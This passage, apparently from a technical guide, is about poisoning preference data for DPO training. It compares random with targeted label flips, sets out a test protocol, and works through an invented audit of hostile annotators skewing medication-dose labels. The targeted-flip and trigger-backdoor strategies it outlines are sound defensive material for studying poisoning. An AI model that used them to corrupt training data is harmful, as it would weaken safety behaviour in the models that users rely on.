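| Chang and colleagues, last stage | 106 billion parameters, 12 billion active at a time | 75,815 prompts, scored by a reward model |

Rufus-Air has about 140 times as many parameters as GPT-2-large, the only language model that Zhou and colleagues trained. Their test set contained about 170 prompts, so a win rate of 60% in a single run has a standard error of nearly four percentage points.

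It is hard to say whether larger models would be more robust. They can memorize reversed labels and learn narrower exceptions, which helps an attacker. But they may start with features that separate good answers from bad ones more clearly, and Im and Li found that such separation helps plain DPO tolerate random flips.

### What random flips leave untested

Testing only with random flips can change which method looks best. In the SHP experiment by Yang and colleagues, regularized Trim-K did slightly better against targeted flips than removing the same number of comparisons at random. Against random flips, its divergence from clean DPO was 0.004 higher than that of random removal. A developer who tested only random flips would have concluded that Trim-K's scores did not help, and would have ranked first the debiased loss, which did worst against targeted flips.

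Some of the apparent robustness may also come from ordinary regularization. Zhou and colleagues flipped about 27% of otherwise unaltered labels and trained a model on them with the debiased loss. It did better than a model trained with plain DPO on the original labels. They suggest that the noise acts much like label smoothing and may reduce over-optimization.

Random flips also almost never concentrate on one topic, whereas an attacker's flips can. If 1% of labels are reversed at random, the chance that a topic with 100 comparisons receives ten or more reversals is below one in a million. A test that uses only random flips also leaves out edited answers, shared biases such as a preference for length, and trigger backdoors.

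### A test protocol

1. **Clean-data cost.** Train plain DPO and each candidate method on the stored labels. In the SHP experiment, regularization alone produced a divergence of 0.069 without any attack, more than random flips of 30% of the labels did to plain DPO.
2. **Random flips.** Reverse 1%, 5% and 20% of the labels, and add any rate that the access records suggest. Yang and colleagues describe their own 30% as a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks.
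3. **Chosen flips.** Reverse the same numbers of labels in three ways: on the comparisons with the largest feature differences, on as few topics as possible, and towards a particular target policy.
4. **A wrong ε.** Give each method half and twice the true rate.
5. **Several seeds.** Repeat every condition with at least three. Even evaluating one model repeatedly gives different scores. *Olmo 3* reports an average standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, so comparing two models to within a standard error of 0.5 points takes 13 evaluations of each. Differences between training runs come on top of that.
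6. **Human judgement.** For each method, have people make at least 1,000 comparisons of answers to held-out prompts, without knowing which method produced them. A model that helped clean the data should not be the only judge. Yeh and Li, for example, used the same version of GPT-4o for one of their cleaning methods and for measuring win rates.
7. **Rare prompts.** Write at least 300 prompts for each sensitive topic. If none of 300 produces a bad answer, the failure rate on such prompts is below 1% with 95% confidence. Planting a known trigger in a copy of the data also shows how easily the pipeline learns one, though it cannot reveal a trigger that somebody else has planted.

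With three methods and three seeds, the first three steps alone take 117 training runs. A developer can do most of them on a small model and repeat at full size the few that determine which method to use.

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer wants to train an 8-billion-parameter chat model with DPO on 200,000 comparisons, each labeled by one of 300 annotators. The developer's own model generated all the answers. All figures here are invented or calculated from invented ones.

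*Access.* The developer can verify from signed logs that nobody has changed the labels or answers since collection, so the remaining threat is hostile annotators. The developer plans for three of them working together. The three busiest annotators supplied 4,000 labels in total, which gives K = 4,000 and ε = 2%. This limit depends on a judgement about collusion that no statistic in the data could confirm.

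The annotators had all passed the entry test that *HPSv3* uses, which requires at least 16 correct answers on 20 pairs with known answers. Passing is weak evidence that an annotator is reliable, because someone who is right only 70% of the time has a 24% chance of passing, and a saboteur can pass by answering honestly.

Annotators received random items but could skip them, so they could have concentrated on one topic. For each of 100 topics, the developer adds up the labels from the three annotators who contributed most to it. The top three's share is highest on medication doses, where they gave 60 of the 1,000 labels, or 6%. On that topic, 70% of labels favour the more cautious answer. Reversing 60 labels can change this figure by at most six points, so without an attack it would have been between 64% and 76%. If the comparisons are similar enough to treat as one group, the reward difference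 is between 0.58 and 1.15, apart from sampling error. Three annotators could therefore have weakened or exaggerated the preference for caution but not reversed it.

To measure slips, each annotator also answered 40 easy check questions, and 3.5% of the 12,000 answers were wrong. But in the most one-sided large group of comparisons, 97% of labels agree, so a flip rate shared by the whole dataset cannot exceed 3%. If the rate is 3%, plain DPO underestimates the log-odds of a 90% preference by 0.24. If the true rate is 1% but the developer enters 3%, the debiased loss overestimates the same log-odds by 0.21, so the correction could add about as much error as it removes.

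*Individual annotators.* The average annotator supplied 667 labels, far more than the 30 to 50 per person in the simulations of *Users as Annotators* (2025). This is enough to estimate an annotator's overall error rate, but it is only about seven labels per topic. The developer therefore looks for annotators who oppose everyone else on some topic, finds 12, and gives each of them 19 factual questions on that topic. The developer keeps the labels of the 11 who pass. The other annotator gets 14 wrong and had often chosen between long answers in under two seconds, so the developer removes that person's 610 labels.

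On 384 frozen features, the fitted log-odds reach 5 and ξ is 0.0005. With ε = 2%, the term ε/(γξ) in the bound is about 6,000, while the rewards span only 5. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit, and it would not cover the fine-tuned network anyway.

The developer trains three methods with three seeds each. Human judges compare the trained models' answers with those of the model before DPO, making 3,000 judgements for each win rate. The last column comes from runs in which the developer reversed 60 chosen labels on medication doses. Without those reversals, plain DPO gave safe answers to 94% of the medication prompts.

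| Method | Win rate, stored labels | Win rate, 5% random flips added | Safe medication answers, 60 chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 61.5% | 60.2% | 93% |
| Debiased loss, η = 3% | 61.9% | 61.0% | 92% |
| Trimming the least likely 5% | 60.3% | 60.1% | 84% |

The difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the debiased loss has no clear advantage. Trimming does worse on the medication prompts because it discards honest labels that favour short, cautious answers over the detailed ones that people usually prefer.

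The developer uses plain DPO on the remaining 199,390 comparisons and pays new annotators $500, at 50 cents a label, to relabel the medication topic. In the next collection round, the developer will limit how many items on one topic any annotator can label.

The developer can claim that no three annotators together supplied more than 2% of the labels, or more than 6% on any of the 100 topics. It can also report that reversing 60 deliberately chosen labels on medication doses lowered the share of safe answers from 94% to 93%, averaged over three seeds. It cannot call the model "robust to 2% corruption", because that would allow 4,000 flips, which could reverse every label on several topics, and no test covered that case. The claim also does not cover trigger backdoors or subjects narrower than the listed topics, and it no longer applies if the model goes through another training stage before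 release.
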